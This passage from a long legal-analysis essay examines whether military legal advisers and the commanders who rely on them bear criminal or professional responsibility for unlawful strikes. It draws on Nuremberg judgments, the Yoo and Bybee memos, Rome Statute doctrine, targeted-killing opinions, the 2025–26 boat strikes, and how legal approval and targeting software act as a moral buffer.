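| Order | What Lehmann did | Finding |
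|---|---|---|
| Commissar Order, to kill captured Soviet political officers | Made an immaterial change to the wording | No criminal connection |
| Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order, to let troops punish Soviet civilians without trial | Wrote drafts and insisted on excluding the courts | Guilty |
| Commando Order, to kill captured commandos | Helped to produce it and suggested ways to make it look lawful | Guilty |
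| Night and Fog decree | Shaped the final text and arranged for the Justice Ministry to try the prisoners | Guilty |
| Terror and Sabotage decrees, against resistance in occupied countries | Helped put his superiors' wishes into effect | Guilty, in a minor role |

The judges were harshest about the Barbarossa order. Some army leaders had wanted to leave doubtful cases to the military courts. Lehmann objected: "Once we take this step, we must take it fully." He expected that the courts would acquit people for lack of evidence and that Hitler would criticise the courts for it. The tribunal concluded that he had been ready to sacrifice innocent lives to spare the courts that criticism.

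Lehmann's work on the Commando Order was more like giving a false legal opinion. He knew that the order was criminal because he had read telegrams in which Admiral Canaris, the head of military intelligence, said so. He still suggested arguments that "by a strained construction" might give it "some appearance of legality", and the judges thought he did not believe these arguments. They convicted him because he helped produce the final order, although they found that he added nothing to its "inherent viciousness".

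In *Crimes of Law*, a survey of trials of lawyers, Off (2026) writes that the tribunal treated Lehmann as the equivalent of a field commander and his advice as military orders. The judgment's discussion of Lehmann's own acts does not support this well, because it repeatedly describes the work of a staff officer and treats making a criminal order effective as the crime. The difference matters for modern advisers, who also serve on staffs and command no troops.

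The same judgment covers Otto Woehler, chief of staff of an army in whose area mobile killing units murdered about 90,000 people. The tribunal found that he knew about the killings. Because he was not the commander, it convicted him only for his own acts, such as signing orders that assigned the units to particular places, and not for his commander's criminal orders. By this reasoning, a lawyer who is in the operations room and knows about a criminal strike is not guilty for that alone, but could be guilty for signing the approval.

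Another Nuremberg tribunal made a similar distinction in the Ministries Case, which Off recounts. It acquitted Otto Meissner, who had passed on orders to transfer prisoners to the Gestapo knowing that they would die, because his part was "hardly more than that of a messenger". It rejected the same kind of defence from Hans Lammers, who had turned Hitler's programmes into law, and said that he was not "a notary public certifying the acts of others". A legal adviser who approves a strike is more than a messenger if they had a real chance to refuse.

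Lehmann and the convicted defendants in the Justice Case helped to write or run criminal programmes over months or years, and knew what those programmes would do. An adviser who wrongly decides that a warehouse is a military objective, or that twelve expected deaths are not excessive, has not done anything similar. A lawyer who drafts a standing authorisation to bomb the home of anyone who scores above a cut-off comes closer to what those defendants did, because the authorisation can affect thousands of attacks. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the authorisation was criminal and that the lawyer knew it.

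### Prosecutions since Nuremberg

Off finds that later cases against lawyers have been rare and have mostly involved judges and prosecutors. The usual charge is sentencing people without a fair trial. Argentina has convicted judges and prosecutors of crimes against humanity under its military dictatorship, and in January 2025 the ICC's prosecutor asked for a warrant against the chief justice of Afghanistan. None of the cases in Off's survey concerns approval of a strike, and Off describes military legal advisers as "largely immune from any legal responsibility for their advice". However, a force might have reprimanded an adviser without announcing it.

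A prosecution in the United States also faces political obstacles. A former military prosecutor, writing in Just Security about recent American lethal strikes, argues that service members are badly exposed to criminal charges but are unlikely to be held accountable. They might claim an immunity derived from the president's, though he thinks a presidential pardon is much more likely.

### Professional discipline

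Ethics rules can cover conduct that criminal law does not. Army lawyers represent the Army rather than the commander, and they must follow both the Army's rules of professional conduct and those of the state that licensed them. According to Cohen's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, the Army's rules prevail for official work if the two conflict. The Army's rules require competent advice, so an adviser who never opens the target folder could breach them even without knowing that anything was wrong.

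The most important test of these rules involved civilian lawyers. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the rest of the government, approved brutal interrogation methods, including waterboarding, for the CIA. John Yoo wrote much of the advice, and Jay Bybee signed the main memos. In 2003 Yoo also sent the Pentagon a memo on military interrogations.

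After investigating for about five years, the department's ethics office concluded in July 2009 that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice. It planned to refer both men to their state bars. David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled the finding in January 2010. He thought the memoranda were seriously flawed, but said the ethics office had not applied a clear, established standard. He reduced the finding to "poor judgment", which the department does not treat as misconduct, so the department made no referral. Yoo returned to teaching law at Berkeley, and Bybee remained a federal appeals judge.

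According to Off's summary, Parsi argues that Yoo's conduct could meet the elements of aiding and abetting because the memoranda turned torture from individual misconduct into official policy. No prosecutor has tested this. The disciplinary case suggests that investigators may struggle to tell a dishonest opinion from an extreme but sincere one, even after a long investigation with access to drafts and emails. An adviser's three-word entry on a target list would give them much less evidence.

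Complaints against government lawyers may become harder to pursue. In March 2026 the Justice Department proposed a rule under which the Attorney General would review complaints about its lawyers' official work first, and would ask state bars to suspend their own inquiries during that review. The rule would not cover judge advocates, but it would cover the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions can determine what military lawyers can advise.

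### Three invented advisers

Suppose software wrongly marks a baker as a fighter, and a strike on his home kills him and his family. Three advisers, Reed, Moss and Lane, might each have approved this strike in different circumstances.

Reed and the commander have both seen a sample in which 40 of 100 names on the list were wrong. Reed still approves strikes on 50 homes because the headquarters wants more targets. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 identifications are correct is less than one in 100 billion. Reed is therefore practically certain that she has approved strikes on civilians, though she cannot say which strikes those are.

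Statistical certainty of a mistake cannot be enough to make an adviser liable, because it would make any adviser in a long war a criminal. Even if only one name in ten were wrong, a list of 50 targets would have a 99.5 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. Reed's position is worse because she knows that the identifications are too poor to meet the duty to verify, and that further checks would remove many of the errors. A court applying customary law might convict her, since the Yugoslavia tribunal did not require a helper to know the exact crime, as long as the helper knew that one of several crimes would probably occur. The ICC would also have to find that she acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

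Either court would first need to find that the attack was a crime. If Reed had hidden the sample and the commander honestly trusted the list, he might have committed no crime for her to assist. The Rome Statute allows a conviction for committing a crime through an innocent person, but this requires more control over the attack than an adviser usually has.

Moss has never seen the sample and never asks how reliable the list is. He lacks the knowledge required for aiding and abetting, so his main risk is professional discipline or a charge of dereliction. That changes if he suspects the truth and skips the briefing to avoid being told. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it when the person believed the fact was highly probable.

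The Argentine cases show that a lawyer's failure to act can also be criminal. Judges and prosecutors there had a legal duty to investigate petitions on behalf of people who had disappeared, and they failed to do so. But they could tell from each petition that something was wrong, while Moss had no comparable warning in the baker's file.

Lane asks whether anyone has confirmed the man's role without using the software. According to the file, an analyst did so from a separate source, but in fact the analyst only copied the software's result. Lane has not knowingly assisted a crime and has probably met her professional duties, although the analyst may face an inquiry. If she learns about the copying the next morning and leaves her approvals of similar targets in place, she will be in much the same position as Reed.

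### Whether liability would improve legal advice

The argument for liability is that an adviser now has more to fear from refusing a strike than from approving one. A commander can write a poor evaluation of a lawyer who refuses, while no lawyer is known to have gone to prison for approving an unlawful strike. A real risk of prosecution would give Reed a strong personal reason to refuse, which she could also give to a commander who is pressing her to approve.

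The same risk could make other advisers too cautious. A lawyer who fears prosecution over a close judgement about proportionality can easily stay safe by advising against the strike. If that leaves a rocket store intact, the rockets may kill other people. Fear could also lead advisers to keep their advice off the record. The ICRC's casebook notes that attempts to clarify vague parts of the law can meet resistance in military circles because clearer law might make prosecutions easier. An adviser with similar worries might give an opinion only by telephone, or write "no legal objection" without giving reasons, and investigators would lose the evidence they most need.

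These objections are strong against punishing honest mistakes, but much weaker against punishing people like Reed. A lawyer who sincerely believes that a strike is lawful has little to fear from a rule about knowing assistance. The better objection is that the rule rewards ignorance. Reed is at greater risk than Moss because she looked at the sample and he did not ask for it, so an adviser who cared only about personal risk would never request an error rate.

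Professional discipline can correct this if a force requires advisers to ask certain questions and record the answers. Moss would then face discipline for not asking. The force should also protect advisers who report a problem and are overruled. The High Command judgment offers some support for such protection. Woehler testified that he had told his commander about the shooting of 97 Jews at Kodyma, and the tribunal said that if he did so, "this was all that could be expected of him." To keep advice on the record, a force could count an opinion as legal approval only after the adviser has written down the reasons.

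## Whether legal advice protects the commander who relied on it

An adviser's written opinion may become evidence if the commander is later tried for ordering an unlawful strike. Relying on legal advice is usually not a defence in itself, but it can help to prove that the commander was mistaken about the facts, which is often a good defence, or about the law, which rarely is.

### The three claims at the International Criminal Court

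Suppose a commander bombs a house, believing a rocket crew is inside, and kills a family. Most charges require intent and knowledge. Article 30, as given in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. This commander was not aware that he was attacking civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe a commander who claims an absurd one.

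Suppose a commander knows that a target is a tax clerk, but believes the law lets him attack anyone on an armed group's payroll. This is a mistake of law. Article 32, in Public.Law's copy, does not excuse a mistake about whether conduct is a crime under the Statute. A mistake of law helps him only if it negates the mental element or falls under the separate article on orders. His defence could argue that "civilian" is a legal category and that he didn't know the clerk belonged to it. The prosecutor could reply that he knew every fact that made the clerk a civilian. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, because otherwise the officers who knew least about the law would have the best defence.

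Legal advice can help more when the charge concerns excessive civilian harm. A footnote to the ICC's Elements of Crimes requires the accused to have personally judged the harm excessive, based on the information he had. A commander who expected twelve civilian deaths, and sincerely accepted a lawyer's careful advice that this was not excessive, could argue that he never judged the harm excessive. The court might still disbelieve him if the only target was a lookout.

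The Rome Statute does not list reliance on a lawyer's advice as a defence. Just Security's *ICC Afghanistan Torture Investigation Likely to Turn on Criminal Intent*, which discussed the Justice Department's advice on interrogation, described the defence as untested at the International Criminal Court. The prosecutor would have to examine each defendant's claim separately and consider whether an ordinary person would have known, despite the advice, that the acts were unlawful.

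### Why a lawyer's approval is not a superior order

Article 33 can excuse a person who committed a war crime on the order of a government or a superior. According to the text on Public.Law, the accused must have been legally obliged to obey and must not have known the order was unlawful, and the order must not have been manifestly unlawful.

A legal adviser on the commander's staff is a subordinate giving an opinion, and an opinion that a strike on a house is lawful does not oblige the commander to carry it out. This is also true in Israel, where only an adviser's refusal is meant to bind the commander.

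Article 33 could help the pilot who receives the commander's order. Hearing that a lawyer had approved the house as a target supports his claim that he did not know the order was unlawful. It helps him little on the third condition, that the order was not manifestly unlawful, because an order to bomb a ward full of patients is manifestly unlawful even if a lawyer approved it. A commander who receives an order from a higher headquarters with a legal opinion attached is in the same position as the pilot.

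### American military law

An American commander would be more likely to face a court-martial. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Rules for Courts-Martial* give the killing of an enemy combatant in battle as an example of a justified act, so a commander who mistook a civilian for a combatant would plead a mistake of fact. An honest belief is enough if the mistake concerns an element such as premeditation or knowledge of a particular fact, but the belief must also be reasonable if the element requires only general intent or knowledge. A sincere but careless commander therefore has a stronger defense against some charges than others.

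A mistake of law is ordinarily no defence. The commentary on the rules, which lacks the force of law, allows a few exceptions. One applies when the accused relied on a decision or pronouncement by an authorised public official or agency. For example, someone may have a defence if he claimed benefits because the responsible official told him he was entitled to them. But according to the commentary, a lawyer's advice that something is legal "is not, of itself, a defense".

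A judge advocate is both a lawyer giving advice and a public official whose duties include the law of war, so neither category fits neatly. But the benefits official in the example has the power to decide who gets benefits, while a judge advocate only advises on strikes. The principle that "JAGs advise; commanders decide" therefore makes it harder for a commander to treat the advice as an official ruling. A commander who had followed the Pentagon's Law of War Manual would have a better argument. Before July 2023, for instance, an officer who saw no legal duty to presume civilian status was following the manual.

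The highest American military court has read this exception narrowly. Lexplug's *United States v. Maynulet* summarises the appeal of an Army captain who was convicted over the shooting of a badly wounded Iraqi and said he had misinterpreted general training materials. The court held that he could not raise mistake of law because there was no evidence of an erroneous official pronouncement authorising what he did. A written opinion on a particular strike would be much stronger evidence than misinterpreted training materials, but a court might still treat it only as advice from counsel.

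In 1976 a federal appeals court was more generous to two burglars who had broken into the office of the psychiatrist of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked secret papers on the Vietnam War. The burglars said they had trusted the authority of E. Howard Hunt, their White House superior. In OpenJurist's *United States v. L Barker*, two of the judges conclude that the trial court was wrong to rule out a limited mistake-of-law defence. But the burglars relied on the person in charge, who in a military headquarters is the commander, not the legal adviser.

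### Section 1004 of the Detainee Treatment Act

Congress made reliance on counsel part of a statutory defence in section 1004 of the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, after the Justice Department's interrogation memoranda became public. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the section applies to practices involving "detention and interrogation of aliens" who the president or his designees believe are linked to terrorism that seriously threatens the United States. The government must have officially authorised the practices and determined at the time that they were lawful.

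The accused has a defence if he did not know the practices were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on counsel is "an important factor, among others" in assessing what such a person would have known, according to the text on FindLaw. The section does not provide immunity from prosecution.

Section 1004 covers only detention and interrogation, so it does not apply to an air strike, even one on a suspected terrorist. A prosecutor could argue that Congress protected reliance on legal advice in those two settings and deliberately left out strikes. The defence could reply that the section expressly preserves other defences, so omitting strikes does not remove any defence that already applied to them. Neither argument would make a lawyer's approval a complete defence, since it is only one factor even in an interrogation case.

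### The usual conditions for relying on a lawyer

Just Security calls good-faith reliance on counsel a well-established defence in American criminal law. The treatise chapter *When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense* finds no general defence for relying on a private lawyer's mistaken advice. Both can be right because crimes require different states of mind. If a tax offence requires the accused to know he is breaking the law, sincere reliance on a lawyer's advice can show he did not. If an offence requires only that he meant to do the act, advice that the act was legal usually makes no difference.

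American courts that consider such reliance generally expect the accused to have told the lawyer all the important facts before acting, sought the advice in good faith, and followed it. A commander who asks a third lawyer after two have refused to approve a strike is probably not seeking advice in good faith. One who receives approval to drop a small bomb at night but drops a large one at noon has not followed the advice.

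The lawyer should also be competent and independent. The treatise considers whether advice from any lawyer should count, even a new member of the bar, or only advice from a specialist. The military equivalent of the new lawyer might be a reservist who normally handles courts-martial and is reviewing targets for the first time. Independence is harder to judge from outside. Cohen warns that judge advocates' advice may affect their own promotion, and a commander usually knows this when he asks for advice.

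### One strike and an incomplete package

Suppose software links a phone to the leader of a rocket crew and locates it in a house. Two analysts think the phone may instead belong to a schoolteacher. The officer who prepares the target package leaves out their doubts and the software's role, and writes "crew leader identified by signals intelligence". The adviser approves the strike, the commander orders it, and the bomb kills the schoolteacher and his daughter.

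The legal position depends on who knew about the omissions.

| Who knew | Commander | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Honest mistake of fact | No knowing assistance, but possible discipline if she asked nothing |
| Only the commander | Cannot rely on the advice | Misled, so no knowing assistance |
| Only the adviser | Honest mistake of fact | Serious professional breach; guilty of assisting only if somebody committed a crime |
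| Both, and she approved anyway | Told her everything, but probably has no complete defence | Possible accomplice |
| Both, and she required a second source that he did not wait for | Did not follow the advice | Probably did her job |

If neither the commander nor the lawyer knew, the legal approval adds little to the commander's defence. He could argue that errors in the file misled him even if no lawyer had seen it. Consulting a lawyer may help to show that he took reasonable care, particularly if he also asked how staff had identified the man. The officer who removed the doubts faces the greatest legal risk, especially if he believed that the phone belonged to the teacher.

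If the commander knew of the analysts' doubts but the adviser did not, she approved a strike on a confirmed crew leader, not the strike he ordered on a doubtful target. Her opinion could hurt him, because a prosecutor would ask why he had not told her. But knowing that analysts have doubts is different from knowing that the man is a civilian. If they thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the phone was the teacher's, the ICC might well find that the commander lacked the knowledge required for an intentional attack on civilians. If they put the chance at 95 per cent, his claim to have believed otherwise would be hard to accept. Somewhere between these figures, the strike breaches the duty to verify without clearly being a crime under the Rome Statute. He would have faced a greater risk of conviction at the Yugoslavia tribunal, which accepted recklessness.

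Article 28 of the Statute can make civilian superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they "consciously disregarded information" that clearly indicated those crimes (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy). Article 30 has no such wording for people who commit the crime themselves.

Suppose instead that the commander knew about the software but not about the doubts. That knowledge alone would not incriminate him, since software may match phones more reliably than people do. He should still have told the adviser about the software, because the adviser might otherwise have assumed that an analyst had made the match by listening to the man's calls.

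If the adviser alone knew, perhaps because she had read the analysts' note in the target folder, the commander has still told her everything he knew. Criminal guilt generally depends on what a person knew himself, not on what his staff knew. He can therefore still claim a mistake of fact, and she may not be guilty of assisting a crime because he may not have committed one.

If the commander and the adviser both knew, the case is partly about the law. She might have advised that the match was probably right and that the law requires no more than that. He gave her the facts and acted on her answer, so he may meet all the ordinary conditions for reliance. Under the commentary to the court-martial rules, reliance is still not a defence in itself, but it is good evidence that he believed the target was lawful. It is much weaker evidence if the analysts had told them both that the man was almost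 certainly a teacher.

### Good faith and the state's responsibility

The schoolteacher was a civilian in every version, whatever the adviser concluded. Whether the commander acted reasonably depends on the information and checks behind his decision. The adviser's opinion is evidence of what the commander believed and how careful he was. A court can accept that he acted in good faith and still find that his headquarters did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

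Acquitting the commander does not clear the state either. Under Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute, the rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations when the case demands it.

This matters most when neither the commander nor the adviser knew of the analysts' doubts. Both may be innocent, but the state's analysts had recorded those doubts and one of its officers had removed them. A government cannot easily claim to have taken every feasible precaution when one part of its army withheld information from another. An opinion from one of its lawyers does not help, because a state cannot excuse a breach of international law by approving it internally.

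### Whether commanders should have a defence

Maurer (2026), in *Can We Do This?*, discusses recent remarks by General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who separated the question "can we do this?" from "should we do this?", a distinction Maurer calls important. A legal opinion on the schoolteacher's house would address only the first question. Under American military law, relying entirely on the lawyers' answer to that question mostly does not protect a senior leader, though he may expect it to.

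There is a good case that legal advice should offer commanders more protection. Few of them can judge a dispute about membership of an armed group for themselves, and the military tells them to ask a lawyer. In November 2025, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, Caine's legal counsel, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, advised commanders who are unsure whether an order is lawful to consult their legal adviser. It seems unfair to punish an officer who honestly sought advice and followed it. Doing so would also give commanders less reason to consult a lawyer, because asking would not make them safer. At an event held by the think tank CNAS, a former commander said he wanted thorough advice from his judge advocate so that he could decide for himself where to take risks. That would have been hard with an adviser he did not trust.

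The main objection is that commanders would seek advice for protection. Wendel, in *Golden Shields*, compares the Justice Department's legal opinions to pardons issued in advance. He quotes Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the office that writes them, as saying that such an opinion "effectively guarantees immunity from prosecution by a later administration". This is because of entrapment by estoppel, a doctrine that bars a government from prosecuting someone for conduct if they reasonably relied on its assurance that the conduct was lawful. However, Price (2020), in *Reliance on Executive Constitutional Interpretation*, considers it unresolved how the executive's internal guidance on constitutional questions should affect later cases against officials who relied on it. The doctrine's reasoning also has little force in a foreign court or at the ICC, because neither gave the assurance.

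Commanders have more reason to press for a legal opinion the more it protects them, and some American advisers may now find that pressure harder to resist. Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department* reports that Hegseth called the top military lawyers he dismissed potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military* argues that such remarks raise doubts about whether the administration is complying with the spirit of the statute protecting those lawyers' independence. Widmar is also leaving, nearly a year before his term ends, but he told Rutledge that his reasons were personal (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*), so his departure is weak evidence of pressure.

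These objections are strong against making legal approval a complete defence, but much weaker against letting a court consider it as evidence of good faith, provided the commander can show what he told the lawyer. A force could make that easier to prove by saving the exact version of the target package that the adviser read, her questions, and a log of every deletion. In the schoolteacher's case, that record would help an honest commander show good faith and would identify the officer who removed the analysts' doubts.

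## How legal approval justifies strikes and spreads responsibility

A lawyer's approval can affect a strike as soon as the commander receives it, however a court later judges that approval. On one account, lawyers restrain force by stopping or changing unlawful attacks. On another, they make force easier to use and defend, because a commander with legal approval feels surer of the attack and can cite the approval afterwards. Both can be true of the same strike. For example, a lawyer may save lives by insisting that a warehouse beside a clinic be hit at night with a small bomb, and the commander can still tell reporters that lawyers approved the strike.

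### Evidence that lawyers restrain force

For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, Dickinson (2007) interviewed American judge advocates who had served with troops in combat and advised commanders daily. She found that they had largely absorbed the values of international law, including limits on force, and tried to apply them. To explain when they succeed, she drew on organisation theory, which studies how an institution's structure and culture shape behaviour. She argues that lawyers are most effective when they serve alongside the troops, believe in the rules, report through their own hierarchy and can attach consequences to compliance.

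Dickinson's evidence comes from lawyers describing their own work, and they may remember their successes better than their failures. She accepts that they do not always prevail and that their stories do not prove that the military always obeys the law. Interviews also can't establish what a commander would have done without a lawyer. That would require comparing similar units with and without legal advice, or counting the strikes that changed after review.

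Some commanders support the view that legal advisers act as a restraint. In *Judge Advocates General* (2025), a transcript of an event at the think tank CNAS, Admiral John Richardson, a former head of the US Navy, recalls having his lawyer at every morning meeting. James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military appeals court, adds that officials move on if no lawyer is present. But he also says judge advocates are used to working towards a yes, so he told those on his staff that the mission was to get to "yes with honor".

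The Israeli reservist who complained that lawyers cost the army targets was also describing restraint, though he thought it a mistake.

### Evidence that lawyers make force easier to use

Craig Jones's book *The War Lawyers* draws on his interviews with military lawyers. In his summary for the Lieber Institute, one lawyer calls his support a vital psychological part of "getting human beings to … kill other human beings". Another describes himself as the judge and his commander as "the jury and executioner". Jones also found that the lawyers who brought legal advice into operations after Vietnam saw it as a chance for "force-multiplication", or getting more fighting power from the same troops.

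Jones argues that the law helps armies to kill by marking some violence as permitted, but he does not claim that lawyers approve everything. One lawyer told him that his advice could make commanders hesitate or depart from their intuition. In *almost divine power*, Jones (2021) adds that these legal boundaries do not always help to tell right from wrong, particularly when the decision is to end a life.

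In *Of War and Law* (2006), Harvard law professor David Kennedy argues that law operates within war rather than judging it from outside. Commanders, governments and humanitarian groups all use the same legal language strategically. A general who calls civilian deaths "proportionate" is claiming a privilege to cause them, which a critic tries to take away by calling them "disproportionate". Kennedy worries that an officer who can say an attack was legal may stop experiencing it as his own choice. He wants people who decide to kill to feel that they were free to decide otherwise, and to answer for their decision.

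The two accounts disagree mainly about what would happen without lawyers. Suppose a commander considers 100 strikes and, without legal advice, would carry out 80. Lawyers talk him out of 10 of those but reassure him about 15 of the 20 he would have rejected, so he carries out 85. The lawyers did prevent 10 attacks, but a critic would also be right that legal advice increased the number of strikes.

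The increase is not necessarily bad, because some of the 15 may be lawful attacks on rocket stores that the commander wrongly thought the law protected. But a force that counts only refusals will notice the ten but not the 15.

### Approval as a moral buffer

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) uses the term "moral buffer" for something that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. The paper is mainly about computer screens and was written when operators could redirect a missile in flight from 1,000 miles away. Its examples include a cruise missile planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. APACHE's designers meant it as a consultation tool, but a tired doctor could come to feel that the computer had decided to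 switch off life support.

Cummings draws part of her evidence from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to another person. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 per cent refused when they could not. She also cites interviews in which computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. But she presents the moral buffer as a possibility, and did not test it on officers.

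Cummings defines a "moral buffer" broadly enough to include a process as well as a machine, so a legal review could qualify. The commander sees neither the site nor the people in it, only a line saying "Legal: yes". If he thinks "the lawyers decided this", the approval has distanced him from the decision, much as APACHE, software that predicts whether intensive-care patients will survive, might distance a doctor. The best evidence that this happens is the testimony Jones collected, especially from an Air Force lawyer who said that commanders came to him for moral absolution. His remark describes how commanders seemed to him, and does not establish that they felt less responsible or struck more often.

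A legal adviser can also have the opposite effect. An adviser who says "you expect to kill fifteen patients, and I think that is excessive" makes the patients feel closer. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two experimenters gave contradictory instructions, and none of the volunteers went on to the highest shock. Open disagreement between people in authority may therefore make it much harder to carry on. Legal approval probably works as a buffer mostly when it is brief and unanimous and does not mention the people the strike will kill.

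Like legal approval, a machine's recommendation can make people feel less responsible for a strike. Cummings suggests that a computer becomes another member of the group, and people can shift responsibility onto it. Jones, interviewed by Democracy Now! in March 2026, called software that nominates targets "a really persuasive technology". The commander can tell himself that the system found the target and the lawyer cleared it. The lawyer can think that the system and the analyst established the facts, and that the commander will decide.

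In the experiments with Israeli personnel, however, participants were more reluctant to approve high-casualty strikes when a machine recommended them. Knowing that a machine recommended a strike may therefore make officers more careful. But the experiments did not test what happens when a lawyer has already approved the machine's target. If legal approval removes the reluctance, the machine and the lawyer together would distance officers from responsibility more than either would alone. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same machine-generated file with and without a legal opinion, then asking whether they would strike and how responsible they would feel.

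### How officials defended targeted killing

The American campaign of targeted killing after 2001 shows how governments cite legal review in public to justify strikes. In March 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer, said in a speech that American targeting, including by drones, complied with all applicable law. Two years later Eric Holder, the attorney general, defended killing American citizens who had joined al-Qaeda and argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process did not require a court's involvement. The speeches described standards and careful internal review, but the government kept the underlying legal opinions secret.

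The most important opinion concerned Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric in Yemen. In July 2010, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved killing him, and a drone strike killed him in September 2011. In 2014, a federal appeals court ordered the government to release much of the opinion. The judges reasoned that officials had relied on the legal analysis in public and so had lost the right to keep it secret.

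The released text made substantive legal arguments, including that a statute against murdering Americans abroad did not cover a lawful military operation. But because the government withheld the intelligence on al-Awlaki, readers could judge only whether the law permitted killing someone who fit the opinion's description, not whether al-Awlaki fit it.

Officials had said that they targeted people who posed an "imminent" threat. According to a related Justice Department paper, leaked in 2013, this did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Most listeners would have understood "imminent" much more narrowly.

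The documents also contain evidence of restraint. Guidance that President Obama approved in 2013, and the government released in redacted form in 2016, set rules for strikes outside active war zones. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would die, a stricter standard than the law of armed conflict sets. It also required lawyers to review nominated targets before senior officials considered them. The public has never learned how many nominations the lawyers rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review often changed the outcome or mainly gave officials something to cite.

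### The 2025 removals and the boat strikes

In February 2025 Hegseth removed the services' top lawyers to clear what he called roadblocks. Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes* lists the Army, Navy and Air Force as the services affected, while Maurer, a retired judge advocate, mentions only the Army and Air Force. Maurer adds that Hegseth replaced them with less experienced National Guard officers, contrary to past practice and the statutes on selection.

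Hegseth's explanation supports the restraint account, because there would be no reason to remove a roadblock that stopped nothing. But the administration still wanted legal approval. On 2 September 2025 American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that the government accused of carrying drugs. By the end of September 2026 they had carried out 70 strikes and killed at least 234 people. There is no public evidence that software nominated the boats, but the campaign is a useful test of what legal approval does when military and civilian lawyers may disagree.

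The approval came from the same office that had cleared the killing of al-Awlaki. Its secret opinion reportedly argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug smugglers. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off on Deadly Boat Strikes* dates the written opinion to 5 September 2025, three days after the first killings, but another report places it in July. Even if the September date is right, lawyers may have given oral advice before the first strike.

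Baker told the CNAS audience he feared that the administration had asked the Justice Department to override the judge advocates. In November 2025 NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which runs operations in the region, had disputed that the strikes were lawful. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers had raised such concerns. Maurer cites a report that the command's head retired early after his objections were not heeded. If these reports are accurate, the military's advisers tried to restrain the campaign, and a civilian office gave the legal approval it needed.

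The first attack, which left two men clinging to wreckage, also involved legal advice on the spot. Turse (2025) reported in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that Admiral Frank Bradley consulted his command's top lawyer before ordering the second strike, which killed the two men. According to an unnamed lawmaker cited in NextShark's *Military lawyer's role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny*, Bradley told members of Congress in a closed session that the lawyer had deemed the strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected.

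That account is third-hand, and the lawyer's own version is not public. The law forbids attacking shipwrecked people who are out of the fight, and five people briefed on the operation said that the men seemed to be signalling for help, rescue or surrender. Four former military lawyers criticised the claim that these gestures were not a surrender. If the lawmaker's account is right, legal approval did not restrain the strike, and both that approval and the silence of everyone else in the room became part of its defence. Some of those people may have kept quiet because the lawyer had already answered.

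Officials have publicly relied on the secret opinion, much as they did with targeted killing. A White House official told MS NOW that every boat strike fully complied with the law of armed conflict (*Secret memo, public strikes*). Civil liberties groups sued to obtain the opinion. On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer found that the Pentagon had treated it as its "effective law and policy", according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret* (2026). He wrote that agencies "cannot claim surprise" after so many public statements embracing it, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder' at Sea*.

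A US judge rejected two grounds for keeping secret the legal opinion that justified strikes on boats, but did not decide whether it was confidential advice to the president. In late October he gave the government 14 days to tell him privately who had read the opinion, when and for what purpose, according to ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe que justifica ataques a lanchas* (2026). The answers could show whether the commanders who relied on the legal approval had read the reasons for it.

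The opinion may be meant partly as protection. One of the groups that sued says the opinion reportedly claims to shield personnel from prosecution (Common Dreams, *Rights Groups Argue Trump Orders Have 'Murdered Over 210 Civilians With No Sound Legal or Moral Basis'*). That would give the people carrying out the strikes a reason to value it even if they found its arguments weak.

Officials have also placed responsibility for the strikes on different people and agencies. In the opinion piece *The U.S. is still killing people at sea. It must explain why*, Duffy (2026) observes that Hegseth first stressed the president's authority for the strikes, while later reports described them as directed by General Francis Donovan, Southern Command's new head. Donovan had told Congress that boat strikes "aren't the answer". The White House official relied on intelligence agencies' assessment that each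 boat was linked to a designated terrorist group. But Senator Tim Kaine says briefings to Congress did not list the presence of drugs among the targeting criteria.

The analysts can therefore say they only assessed the link, and the lawyers can say they only explained what such a link permits. The commander can say he acted on both the assessment and the legal advice. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable for Illegal Boat Strikes* (Maurer, 2026) describes how hard it would be for a future administration to decide whom to prosecute.

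### Sharing responsibility and diluting it

Suppose the force bombs the warehouse, kills the night watchman and finds only flour. As in the earlier truck-detector example, everyone relied on someone else's check, and nobody asked whether the trucks were good evidence of rockets. The vendor can truthfully say that its software identified the trucks correctly.

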